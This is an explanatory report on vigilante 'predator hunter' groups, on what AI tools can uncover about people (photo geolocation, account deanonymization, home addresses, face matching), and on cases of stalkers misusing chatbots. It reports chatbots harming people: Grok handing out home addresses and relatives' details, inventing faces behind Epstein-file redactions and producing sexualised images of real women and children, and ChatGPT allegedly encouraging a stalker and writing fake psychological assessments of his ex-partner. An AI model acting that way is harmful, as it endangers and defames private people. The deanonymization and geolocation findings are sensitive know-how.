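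At least 10 suspects in Britain took their own lives between 2017 and early 2022, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. That number doesn't show how much the livestreams contributed, since an arrest for a child sex offence is itself devastating. But a livestream adds public humiliation, and relatives suffer too. One suspect's wife wrote to the police that she had learned of the allegations while the video was going up online, and that she was sobbing and could not stand.

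Some groups also profit from a suspect's distress. KGOU (2025) describes the videos of an Oklahoma group with 169,000 Facebook followers. In one, viewed 5.3 million times, the leader insists that a man shave off an eyebrow. In another popular clip, a man threatens suicide with a knife after the leader has interrogated him. The leader says that he and his colleagues are just dads trying to protect children. The Watonga Republican's *Predator Hunters' Tactics Concern Police, Advocates* reports that one of the group's cases collapsed after almost four months because, its members said, the suspect was mentally disabled. A volunteer called this a technicality, but police say hunters fail to protect vulnerable suspects in cases like this.

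Physical violence is also growing in the United States. The New York Times's *Online ‘pedophile hunters’ are growing more violent — and going viral* (2025) counted more than 170 violent attacks by hunters since 2023. At least 22 individuals and groups took part, and the violence rose sharply in the last year of the count, according to Newser's *Violence Grows Among Pedophile-Hunting Vigilantes* (2025). Most stings are probably not violent, since a YouTube channel counted more than 920 in less than nine months of 2022. But the Times drew on videos and social media posts, so it would have missed attacks that nobody posted. Police1 also mentions a sting that ended with several college students arrested for assault and hate crimes. The hate crime charges suggest that an accusation of child abuse can be an excuse for attacking someone for another reason.

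Cases of mistaken identity are harder to count. When a man arrives at a meeting he arranged in the chat, the group has fairly good evidence that he wrote the messages. If the group instead traces an account to a house, it may find a relative who shares the internet connection, or a stranger whose photo the suspect stole. Extortion may be even less visible, because someone who pays to keep a video offline has a strong reason not to tell the police.

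### Roblox and Schlep

Roblox is an online gaming platform popular with children. Schlep, a 22-year-old YouTuber with more than 600,000 subscribers, exposed people there who he said were trying to abuse children. He said his work had helped lead to six arrests. In August 2025 Roblox closed his accounts and threatened to sue him. Patterson (2025) reports in *Roblox bans and threatens to sue “predator hunter” YouTuber Schlep* that the company's letter accused him of "simulated child endangerment conversations" and of sharing or soliciting personal information.

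Schlep said he had been groomed as a child by a popular Roblox developer and had attempted suicide. He said Roblox brushed off his mother when she reported the man, who groomed other children before the company banned him years later, according to Complex's *YouTuber Says Roblox Threatened Him With Litigation*. If this is accurate, the official reporting route failed in the way hunters say it does. Schlep also said that some of his accounts were in contact with predators when Roblox closed them, as Bounding Into Comics' *US Politicians, Chris Hansen Demand Answers After ‘Roblox’ Takes Legal Action* reports, so the ban may have interrupted cases.

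On 13 August, Roblox said that vigilantes made the platform unsafe even when they seemed well-intentioned (Deltia's Gaming, 2025). It also said that they moved users to other sites for sexual conversations and made such behaviour seem normal (*Roblox–Schlep controversy*). A spokesperson added that vigilantes had a "profit motive" (Sportskeeda, 2025). Schlep objected to being compared with actual predators, and his lawyers later complained that calling him a vigilante misrepresented his work with law enforcement (Gamepressure, *Schlep calls Roblox's outreach a "PR stunt"*).

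Roblox had a good reason to forbid decoys. A moderator who sees an account claim to be 13, talk about sex and suggest moving to another app can't easily tell a hunter from a child in danger, or from an offender posing as a child. Allowing decoys for anyone who claimed to be hunting would also give offenders an excuse. But a rule against decoys protects children only if the platform acts on reports, and by Schlep's account, Roblox had ignored one.

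*Hawley, Durbin Launch Investigation into Child Sexual Abuse on Roblox* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026) says that Roblox reported 65,381 instances of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure. More abuse or better detection could explain the increase, so it doesn't settle who was right.

### Volunteers who work under rules

Trace Labs organises volunteers to search for open-source information about missing people, often in timed contests. It considers only cases in which the police have already asked for the public's help, according to its *Request an Operation*. Volunteers may collect information but may not speculate about what happened. Its *Code of Conduct* states that members are not vigilantes. The findings go to the police force responsible after volunteer analysts have sorted them into a report, as *What we do* describes.

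Trace Labs contestants submitted 2,947 accepted pieces of information on four missing people in November 2025, according to *Behind the Scenes of Trace Labs Reporting* (Brent L., 2025), but that count doesn't show whether anyone was found. Contest rules don't remove the excitement that hunters also feel, and founder Robert Sell admits in *Letter to the Community from Robert Sell* that emotions run high when people compete over real cases. But Trace Labs contestants earn points for information that a judge accepts, whereas a hunter's audience may reward the most humiliating video.

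Sending results only to the police also protects some of the missing people. If a woman flees a violent partner, her family may believe she is missing. If volunteers find her, officers can confirm that she is safe without telling anyone where she lives. If the volunteers posted her location online, the partner could read it.

### What makes citizen work useful or harmful

A hunter group and Trace Labs may use some of the same search skills, but the outcome depends more on who receives the result, whether the public learns the person's name, and whether someone independent checks the identification first. Police who receive a wrong name can discard it after an afternoon's work. A wrong name on a livestream may reach 200,000 people before anyone checks it, and a later correction will not reach all of them.

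These conditions can also conflict. Telling someone to hand everything to the police is poor advice if the suspect is the local police chief, or if officers have ignored earlier reports. Another police force, a child protection charity or a newspaper with an editor and a lawyer may then be a better choice. Newspapers name people, so the checks have to be stricter and come before publication.

A request to an AI assistant often indicates where the result will go. If a user wants help turning 40 messages into a dated report for the police, an officer will check the report. A user who wants the administrator's address by Saturday, when the group goes live, is planning to act without that check.

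## What AI tools can now find out about a person

Whether an assistant could give a hunter group the administrator's name and address by Saturday depends on how well it can do four things: work out where a photo was taken, identify the person behind an account, find where someone lives, and match a face. Researchers have tested these abilities very unevenly. They tested the first two in detail in 2026, while the best-known test of address finding covered 33 names.

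### Locating a photo

The user supplies a photo, and the model replies with a location, often with coordinates and reasons. Many phones store GPS tags in the photo file, but according to *GeoCloak* (2026), removing them doesn't stop the model from locating the photo, because it works from what the picture shows.

In 2025, Bellingcat used its own holiday photos to compare how well AI models could work out where a photo was taken. In June, ChatGPT's o4-mini-high came first, and Google Lens, an image search tool, beat most of the other models. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes Bellingcat's repeat of the test two months later, with 24 models and 20 photos. Google's AI Mode came first, and OpenAI's new GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high. One photo showed a Ferris wheel behind the dunes at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands. Only AI Mode found the right town. Many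 older models picked Scheveningen, a Dutch resort whose Ferris wheel stands on a pier, and two versions of GPT-5 picked a beach in France. The test was small and the models are now old, but it shows that a newer model can be worse at locating photos.

*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger test, using 525 ordinary outdoor photos from around the world, 150 of them of residential scenes. The set excluded famous landmarks and anything that directly gave away the location. Google's Gemini 3 Flash placed 26% of the photos within 1 km and 58% within 25 km. Its median error was 9 km, but its mean error was 521 km because a few guesses were very far off. GPT-5-mini placed 17% within 1 km. Both models are cheap, at less than 20 cents per photo, and a stronger one might do better.

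A circle with a radius of 1 km covers about three square kilometres and can contain thousands of homes, so the freelancer shouldn't expect a model to pick out the house in the photo. But a stalker who would recognise the target's car may not need a more exact location.

Human experts are still better, at least in a game. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, tested 23 models on 42 rounds from the world finals of GeoGuessr, in which players work out where a street-level scene is. They scored each guess from its distance d in kilometres:

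score = 5000 × e^(−d/1492)

The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, equivalent to an error of 207 km. The better guess from the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770, equivalent to 70 km. The contest was uneven, since the players had a map but only one minute, while the model had up to 40 steps and no map. Counting only the better human guess also inflates the human average. Under this formula, an error of 10 km loses only 33 of 5,000 points, so a model can score highly by finding the right region without finding the right street.

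Models are also poor at explaining their guesses. For *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) asked three top GeoGuessr players to write down their reasoning for 500 scenes. The best player named the right country 97% of the time, and the best model 91%. But when the researchers scored how closely the explanations matched, the experts averaged 57 out of 100 against each other, and the best model scored 44 against the experts. Models cited details that weren't in the picture, or settled on a country first and then justified it. A reporter given a plausible location with invented reasons still has to confirm it some other way.

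Newsrooms that publish photos of survivors' homes or streets need to keep AI tools from working out where they are. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini could place 17% of photos within 1 km of the correct location, and still placed 11% after revealing details were removed. Replacing a few details with ones that suggested another place cut this to 2%, but a news organisation can't honestly publish a photo altered like that, so it may be safer to leave the photo out.

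### Linking an account to a person

With some AI tools, a user can supply posts, or an interview with the name removed, and get back a name, a list of candidates or nothing. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer someone's location, job and income from their writing. More recent systems can also name the person.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They gave the agent a description of each person with names, links and other direct identifiers removed. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, so it was right 90% of the time when it gave a name. It mostly gave no answer for the rest. The cost was $1 to $4 per person.

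The team also tried the reverse, starting with a known person and looking for their account among about 89,000. With the system set so that 99% of its matches were right, it found 45% of the accounts, while an older method found 0.1%. People who write more are easier to find. In a test on film fans' posts, the system linked 3% of people whose two sets of posts shared one film, and 48% of those whose posts shared ten or more.

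For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They then told 15 set-ups, using various models, to identify the speakers. The best five each named 47 to 48% correctly. Two of these used open-weight models, which people can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Three models could name 15 to 28% of the speakers even without searching the web.

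These results overstate the risk to an average person, because the people in both tests had put a lot about themselves online. In 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had anonymised and published, Wen and Li verified only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Lermen and colleagues also acknowledge that their test may not reflect how the most privacy-conscious users behave, and an abuse network's administrator is likely to be one of them. The tools probably work worst on careful offenders and best on people who see no reason to hide, including victims and bystanders who chat openly about their job and town.

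This also makes it harder to publish a survivor's account safely. Wen and Li took 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the speaker, and masked the names with standard software. At least one model could still identify the speaker in 85% of them. Instructing the models to protect privacy cut their average accuracy on this sample from 75% to 22%. But of the answers that withheld the name, 58% still described the person in distinguishing detail, and in 37% the model had already come across the name while searching.

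### Finding a home address

In December 2025 the technology site Futurism tested whether Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would reveal people's home addresses. Dupré reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that the site entered the names of 33 people who were not public figures, sometimes adding only the word "address". Grok gave correct, current home addresses for 10 of them, outdated home addresses for seven, and correct work addresses for four. In about a dozen cases it gave addresses and other details for somebody else, often in a list of people with similar names. It flatly refused only once.

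Grok also gave information that nobody had asked for, such as phone numbers, email addresses and the names and addresses of relatives. One answer named several of a person's children. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests. xAI did not respond to Futurism's questions. The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) classes the disclosures as an AI incident rather than a hazard because the harm had already happened.

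Thirty-three names are too few for a precise success rate, and Dupré does not explain how Futurism chose them. Even so, Grok returned the wrong person slightly more often than it returned the right person's current home address.

A chatbot that refuses to give someone's home address may still help the user find it. In *Dear Chatbots*, Justin Sherman (2026), a scholar at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, describes asking four other chatbots for someone's home address. All four refused. He then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he might find one. Both described the kinds of places that hold addresses, and Gemini also named particular people-search sites.

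### Why assembled data does more harm

Grok's defenders could say that it only repeats public information. Futurism's screenshots show a data broker, a company that collects and sells information about people, listed as the source of some of the addresses. Such companies generally don't break US federal privacy law.

Sherman answers that a paper record in a government office is less public than a broker's listing. To get the paper record, a person has to know roughly where the target lives, visit the office, fill in a request and perhaps wait. A broker's website requires little more than a name and a small payment, and it can be used from anywhere in the country. This is a strong argument because stalkers usually don't know the rough location that the paper system required. Sherman adds that abusive people have used brokers for decades to find, stalk and even murder their targets.

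Facts that are harmless separately can also become dangerous together, which researchers call the mosaic effect. A staff page, a running club's results and a school newsletter can together show where a woman will be on a particular morning, even though none of the publishers intended to reveal that. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to rate different ways a stranger might use information about them. The participants rated conclusions assembled from several sources as more invasive than facts inferred from one, but they disagreed widely about whether investigating public information invades privacy at all. People may mind the finished profile more than the individual searches, which would explain both results.

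Investigators of abuse networks assemble data as part of their work, and that data can reveal more than the people in it have disclosed. For example, a table of 40 messages can reveal that two people are related even if neither has said so. The same table is far less dangerous if it contains only usernames.

### Matching a face

A face recognition system compares a photo with a gallery and returns the most similar faces, each with a score. The US standards agency, NIST, runs the main public test. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) used 26.6 million fairly well-controlled photos of 12.3 million people. In August 2026, the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in most of NIST's current scenarios and cut its errors on border photos by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. That percentage doesn't show how many errors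 remain. A blurred picture from a chat group is also much harder to match than a portrait.

Searching a large face database can also turn up lookalikes. If a system wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, a search of 12 million faces would return about 12 false matches. Published accuracy figures can also be too high. According to *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), overlap between the people in the training and test data inflates accuracy tenfold at the strict settings meant to avoid false matches.

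Police have made wrongful arrests after treating a facial recognition match as proof. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes officers who arrested people based on candidate matches that they should have treated as leads to investigate. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the woman spent six months in jail after a false match, and that her lawsuit alleges police in North Dakota had no corroborating evidence. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Nobody can calculate an error rate from that count without knowing how many searches the police ran. The people arrested had a court that could release them, but a man wrongly accused on a hunter group's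 livestream does not.

General-purpose assistants usually decline to name a stranger from a photo. *MMPB* (2025) attributes this mainly to safety training and company policy, not to a lack of ability. In the tests for *MultiPriv* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused most consistently to identify people, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were in between, and many open models refused only occasionally.

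### One wrong name in ten

If a hunter group names 100 suspects using a method that is right nine times in ten, about 10 of the names will belong to innocent people. The group will take them for abusers, and nothing in the list will show which 10 are wrong. The error rate was similar in the Hacker News test, where 25 of the 251 names were wrong.

Keeping only the model's high-confidence answers reduces errors, but not enough. In six of Wen and Li's set-ups, 89 to 97% of the claims that the model marked as high-confidence were right, so 3 to 11 of every 100 such claims would still wrongly name someone.

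The calculation gets worse if some suspects can't be found at all. Everyone in the Hacker News test had a LinkedIn profile, so there was always a right answer. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the general case:

share of names that are right = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

π is the share of suspects whom the method could find. Of those, T is the share it names correctly and M the share it names wrongly. F is the share of the other suspects for whom it still names somebody. In the Hacker News test, π was 1, T was 0.67 and M was 0.07, so 90% of the names were right. Suppose instead that only 20 of 100 suspects have left enough traces to be found, and that F is 0.1 (a figure invented for this example). The method would name about 13 people correctly and 9 wrongly, so only 59% of the names would be right.

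A method can give fewer wrong names by giving fewer answers. In one of Lermen and colleagues' experiments, the system could keep 90% of its names correct even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, but it then identified only about 9% of the people it could have identified. A hunter group with a livestream scheduled may not accept a method that leaves so many people unidentified.

Even a correct name proves only who owns the account, not that the owner has abused anyone.

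### What the assistant adds

Uplift is what the assistant's help adds beyond what the user could easily get without it. Researchers can measure it by giving the same task to people or tools without the assistant and comparing success, errors, time and cost. The result depends heavily on which people or tools they use for the comparison.

A user can even do worse with an AI model than with a search engine. In June 2025 most of the models that Bellingcat tested were worse than Google Lens, a free tool, at working out where photos were taken. The best models were some help even to a professional. Foeke Postma, who ran the test, said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* that they sometimes picked out features he might not have recognised immediately.

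People-search sites already sell addresses for a few dollars or less, often without any serious check on the buyer. An assistant adds little new information for someone willing to pay and sort through the results. But Dupré found these sites crowded and hard to parse, while Grok combined their records with social media profiles and workplace pages in seconds. That convenience could matter most for someone acting on impulse.

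Chen and colleagues made the most direct comparison between AI tools and skilled humans. They gave an AI agent the names and employers of 30 computer scientists who had consented, and had human experts research the same people. The experts found about 15 facts per person in 18 minutes, all of them correct. The agent, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, found about 96 per person in 21 minutes, of which 93% were correct. The errors make the agent less useful to a careful reporter, who would have to check all 96 facts before printing any, than to a stalker, who may need only one true fact.

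Untrained people probably gain the most from these tools. That includes most stalkers, who have no skilled investigator to help them. *GeoAgent* (2026) tested six volunteers with beginner or intermediate experience of GeoGuessr. They played 380 rounds, and their average errors ranged from 1,720 to 3,751 km. Leading models did better. Lermen and colleagues argue that language models mostly use the same clues as a skilled investigator but make the work much cheaper.

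However, published tests can exaggerate what an ordinary user would get. When Shi and colleagues simply asked GPT-5-mini where photos were taken, it placed only 8% of them within 1 km, less than half its score with the full method. Open-weight models now match the best commercial ones on Wen and Li's test, so a determined user whose assistant refuses can turn to another model. Switching still takes time and effort, and Sherman argues that even one extra step between a violent person and an address is worth having.

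## Recorded misuse by stalkers, offenders and crowds

Futurism's test showed that Grok could give out home addresses, but the stalkers in the best-documented cases used AI in other ways. One built chatbots that posed as his victim, another went to ChatGPT for encouragement, and a third, according to his former partner, had ChatGPT write psychological reports about her. Crowds on the social media site X asked Grok to uncover the faces of women and children in the Epstein files.

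The evidence is stronger for the first two cases than for the third. The first man signed a statement of facts and the second pleaded guilty, but the third case rests on a civil complaint.

### A chatbot that posed as the victim

James Florence, an IT worker from Plymouth, Massachusetts, stalked more than a dozen women online over 16 years. He knew them personally, and one had considered him a close friend for most of their almost 20-year friendship. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025) sets out what he admitted. He had harassed one woman, a professor, since about 2014. Between roughly September 2023 and July 2024, he used her name, picture and personal details to create at least three chatbots on two platforms. If a stranger asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real address and add, "Why don't you come over?" 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created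 AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform* describes the site involved as one for AI sex bots.

Florence himself gave the chatbots her address, which he had already posted elsewhere with a photo of her driving licence. The chatbots added an imitation of her that could talk to strangers when he wasn't there. This may be more dangerous than a posted address, because a stranger who has just had a sexual conversation with the imitation may believe that she wants him to visit.

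Florence used at least 15 websites and 30 accounts against her alone. She received dozens of distressing messages and calls from strangers, some of whom threatened to send altered pictures to her colleagues or students unless she made sexual images for them. The statement of facts links those threats to a website where Florence had posted the pictures and her details. It is unclear whether anyone contacted her because of a chatbot.

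Florence pleaded guilty in April 2025 to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing CSAM. A judge sentenced him that July to nine years in prison and 10 years of supervised release, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025). Many of the women still hear from strangers who have come across the material. In February 2025 a fake Twitter account in one woman's name was still online after the company refused to remove it.

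### Encouragement for a stalker

Brett Dadig, a podcaster from near Pittsburgh, harassed 11 women in five states between May and November 2025. He met many of them at gyms. *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) describes how he turned up at their homes and workplaces, followed them, and posted their pictures, names and locations. Two of the women obtained protection orders, and he violated both.

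A federal grand jury indicted him in December 2025. The indictment, quoted at length in Court Watch's *ChatGPT told a violent stalker to embrace the haters, indictment says*, alleges that he called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend". He allegedly said it had told him that "haters" meant money for his podcast and that he might meet his future wife at a gym. He also allegedly said it had advised him to keep messaging women and to visit places where the "wife type" gathers.

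Some of this would be ordinary advice for a lonely man who wanted to meet someone, but it was terrible for Dadig, because several gyms had banned him for harassing women in the summer of 2024. It is unclear whether ChatGPT had any information about the bans. The quotations come from Dadig's account of his conversations, and he had every reason to repeat the flattering answers and leave out any warnings. His guilty plea confirms that he stalked the women, but not that ChatGPT wrote exactly what he said it did.

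It's also hard to know how much difference the encouragement made. Dadig's lawyer told the court that he had bipolar disorder and was severely ill at the time, according to TribLive. The guideline sentence was 41 to 51 months, TribLive also reports. WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026) reports that a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in October 2026.

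### Accusations presented as research

A San Francisco woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe says her former partner used ChatGPT to stalk and harass her. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), contains allegations, not findings. She had not seen his chat logs when she filed it and relied on reports and emails he had sent her, his descriptions of his conversations, and changes in his behaviour.

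Doe alleges that after she ended the relationship, he used GPT-4o in ChatGPT to write dozens of psychological reports about her. He described her as the abuser and himself as the injured party, and the model's output reflected this account. One report scored his integrity at 96% and hers at 26%. Another classed her attempts to get him help as a form of psychological abuse. She says he sent one of these assessments to her family, friends, managers and business associates.

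If this is accurate, the model had only his account of her, so it added little information. It made the account longer and made it look expert, with scores, formal headings and a citation style that doesn't exist. A manager who would delete an angry email from an employee's ex might read a document that looks like a clinical assessment.

According to the complaint, OpenAI deactivated the man's account on 28 August 2025 for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". It rejected his appeal that day but restored the account the next day and apologised for a mistake. He wrote to OpenAI to get his paid subscription back and included a link to one of the reports on Doe. He called the report "AI scientific research" and said the idea came from the worst relationship abuse he had ever suffered.

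On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI herself, named him as her stalker and asked the company to ban him. She says that a support employee called her report "extremely serious and troubling", and that she heard nothing more. His messages became threats. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with assault with a deadly weapon and communicating bomb threats. A court found him incompetent to stand trial, but on 8 April it ordered his release because the state had not moved him to a mental health facility in time.

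Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI said it suspended the account that day, when it first learned of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with Doe's November email, unless OpenAI meant only that it had just learned of the user's release. On 13 April a judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs. OpenAI argued that a block might violate the user's right to free speech, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog whose author had an assistant listen to the hearing. The order did not decide whether Doe's allegations were true. The logs would be much better evidence than the complaint, because they would show what the user asked for and whether the model ever objected.

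### Invented faces in the Epstein files

The law that made the US Justice Department publish its files on Epstein also requires it to hide details that could identify his victims. Within days of the release on 30 January 2026, X users were posting photos with covered faces and asking Grok to "unblur" the women and children in them or say who they were.

The 31 requests that Bellingcat counted were all made between 30 January and 5 February, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1511* (2026). Grok produced an image for 27 of them, though it refused most later requests. Landymore, in *Creeps Are Using Grok to Unblur Children's Faces in the Epstein Files*, adds that a simple search of X turned up at least 20 different photos. The total number of requests was probably higher than the 31 that Bellingcat examined. DW found that one post asking Grok to unblur a girl's face had more than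 17.6 million views.

The faces were guesses, and DW warns that such images create false leads. For example, someone may think an invented face looks like a neighbour's, or run it through a face recognition system and get matches to real people with no connection to Epstein.

Some of the people asking may have sincerely wanted to expose an abuse network, but they still received invented faces. A reporter with press credentials who suspected that officials had hidden an accomplice's face would have received one too.

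Better technology would not make it safe for an assistant to uncover the faces of victims. A wrong face endangers a stranger. DW notes that real information sometimes survives behind a blur or a black box, but a tool that could recover it would expose and endanger the survivors whom the redactions were meant to protect.

Grok was already producing abusive images on a much larger scale. From late December 2025, X users asked it in large numbers to undress real women and children in photos. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to separate estimates by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that, according to the IWF, people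 had also used Grok's separate app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. The X users made their requests in public, and Grok did not require them to give a reason.

The AI detection company Copyleaks, also cited by Indicator, estimated that roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image appeared per minute on 31 December among the images it could observe. At that rate, reaching 1.8 million would take more than three years. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different dates and samples, but a reader who saw only the Copyleaks estimate would have badly underestimated the problem.

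### What a company can detect

An AI company can see conversations that never reach a court. In one Florida case, OpenAI alerted the FBI about a 25-year-old man who had used ChatGPT to plan the kidnapping, sexual assault and murder of his ex-girlfriend. *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* (Lopez, 2026) reports that a court gave him eight years' probation. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reported his guilty plea about two weeks after Lopez's article, so at least one of these small outlets may have the order of events wrong. Neither the alert nor the sentence establishes that ChatGPT gave him any useful help, and it may have refused all his requests.

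OpenAI could act on the man's messages because they described a violent crime. A detection system would have much less evidence against a stalker who asks for a woman's address and says he is writing an article. His request looks like a reporter's, and if the assistant answers it, the conversation may end there.

Company statistics can also put a case in the wrong category. If Doe's account is right, OpenAI's system flagged her former partner for weapons, so a count of accounts flagged for stalking would have missed him. A count of permanently banned accounts would have missed him too, because OpenAI restored his account the next day. Reports from victims can fill some of these gaps, but only if the victims know that their stalker is using an AI model. Doe knew because he sent her the results, but a woman whose stalker had used a chatbot to find her new flat would probably never learn how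 he found it.

Companies also have more reason to publish cases they handled well, such as those in which they alerted the FBI, than complaints they ignored. Doe's allegations became public only through a lawsuit.

### Whether a stricter rule on claimed roles would have helped

If AI assistants had ignored every claim about a user's role that they couldn't check, such as "I am a journalist", this would probably not have prevented any of the misuse described above.

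Florence did not need to claim a role. A platform could have stopped his chatbots by refusing to let users build a sexual character with a real person's name and home address. That rule would apply equally to a novelist and a stalker, and it would barely restrict honest users.

Dadig did not need a cover story either, because he wanted approval rather than information. A model that challenged him might have helped, particularly if he had mentioned the bans or the protection orders. Checking his role could have made him look more trustworthy, because he had a podcast and a claim to work in the media would have been partly true.

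Doe's former partner is the closest match to a stalker who calls his target an abuser and his own work research. But he used the word "research" in an email to OpenAI's staff after the model had already written the report, and the complaint does not show that he needed the word to get the report. The model's acceptance of his version of the relationship seems to have mattered more. It should have declined to score a named private person's character from her ex-partner's account, even if he had been a psychologist, because a psychologist would have needed to hear from her too.

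The Florida man had described a plan to hurt someone, which no occupation would have made acceptable. Other people wanted faces unblurred or clothes removed, which an assistant should refuse to do for anyone. Lawrence Matthews, who was convicted of trading abuse images, really was a journalist, but an assistant should refuse to help anyone trade such images.

In all these cases, asking what the person wanted the AI to do, and to whom, would have been more useful than asking who they were. This approach also helps honest investigators, because an assistant can refuse to imitate a real woman or invent a victim's face without first deciding whether a freelancer is telling the truth, and it can still help the freelancer with a timeline.

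But nobody in these cases is known to have asked an assistant to find a person's address or to identify someone from an anonymous account. Florence kept track of some of his victims with Google searches and alerts from a commercial data site. The cases therefore provide little evidence about the requests for which a claimed role matters most. A stricter rule on roles might make more difference to those requests, because a reporter can have a good reason to want a name or an address.

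### How often offenders pose as investigators

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often offenders pose as journalists or researchers. None of the four men is known to have told an AI model that he was investigating abuse, but four is a very small number. Suppose that they were a random sample of stalkers who use AI, and that a share p of all such stalkers pose as investigators. The chance that none of the four would do so is:

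(1 − p)⁴

The chance that none of four such stalkers posed as an investigator falls to 5% only when the share who do so reaches about 53%. So even if about half of all such stalkers posed as investigators, finding none among four would not be very surprising.

These four men are not a random sample. All lived in the United States and came to the attention of the police. Three drew attention to themselves, Dadig by broadcasting his threats, Doe's former partner by sending his reports to her and to OpenAI, and the Florida man by describing a murder to a chatbot. Florence was more careful and continued for 16 years before his arrest. A stalker with a believable cover story is likely to be careful too, so he is less likely to appear in court papers.

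Members of abuse networks may be even harder to detect. None of these cases involves a network member who asked an assistant how investigators work, perhaps while posing as a charity analyst. Such a question has no obvious victim who could complain, and a useful answer would make an arrest less likely.

Even when a case reaches court, the documents may not include the conversation with the chatbot. Prosecutors had to prove that Dadig stalked 11 women, and they could do that without showing what he typed into ChatGPT. A cover story would matter to a prosecutor mainly as evidence of intent, so an indictment could easily leave it out.

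AI companies are in the best position to find out how often abusers pose as investigators. They could count how many of the accounts they have banned for stalking or child exploitation had claimed to belong to journalists, researchers or moderators, and publish the share. They would also need to count how many ordinary users make the same claim when they ask for the same things. A finding that 10% of banned users had called themselves journalists would be much less alarming if 10% of legitimate users had too. The most convincing liars would not have been banned, so the companies would also have to examine a random sample of unflagged conversations, which would raise privacy problems.

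## How much an unverifiable claim should count

Knowing how often abusers pose as investigators wouldn't let an assistant tell whether a particular freelancer is an abuser. If a reporter and a stalker send identical messages and the assistant has no other information about them, it can't choose to help only the reporter. Its answers may differ slightly by chance, but not according to who is honest.

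The assistant is choosing a response policy, a rule for answering everyone who sends a given message. Askell and colleagues suggest imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and asking which answer would be best overall. An assistant can't determine whether one person is honest, but it can roughly estimate how many of the 1,000 are.

### When helping is better on average

Let p be the share of senders who would use the answer to hurt someone, some of whom may really be journalists. B is the benefit of helping one honest sender, including the benefit to anyone the investigation protects. H is the harm from helping one harmful sender, beyond what that person could easily have done without the assistant.

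If the assistant helps everyone, the average result per sender is:

(1 − p)B − pH

Helping beats refusing when this is above zero, which means that p/(1 − p), the odds of harm, must be less than B/H. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p < B / (B + H)

Doctors use the same arithmetic to decide whether to treat someone who may not be ill, with the probability of disease in place of the probability that the person is honest. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains the classic model, in which treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit to a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm to one who doesn't.

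The comparison is imperfect because a patient who takes an unnecessary drug suffers the side effects personally and could have declined it, while an assistant that helps a stalker harms someone outside the conversation. Djulbegovic and colleagues let patients give harms more weight than benefits, and a developer could likewise count H double because the victim never accepted the risk.

### What a claimed role adds

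Suppose 1,000 people send the freelancer's four-part request and 10 of them are harmful, so p is 1%. (All the numbers here are invented.) Some senders add that they are journalists or researchers. If 60% of the 990 honest senders and 50% of the 10 harmful ones do so, the assistant receives 594 claims from honest senders and 5 from harmful ones. Among the people who claim a role, p is 5 in 599, or about 0.8%.

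The likelihood ratio, L, measures how much evidence the claim provides. It is the share of honest senders who make the claim divided by the share of harmful senders who make it, here 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The claim divides the odds of harm by L:

odds of harm among claimants = [p / (1 − p)] / L

In the example, the claim lowers the odds that the sender is harmful from 1:99 to about 1:119. It is very weak evidence of honesty because harmful senders make it nearly as often as honest ones.

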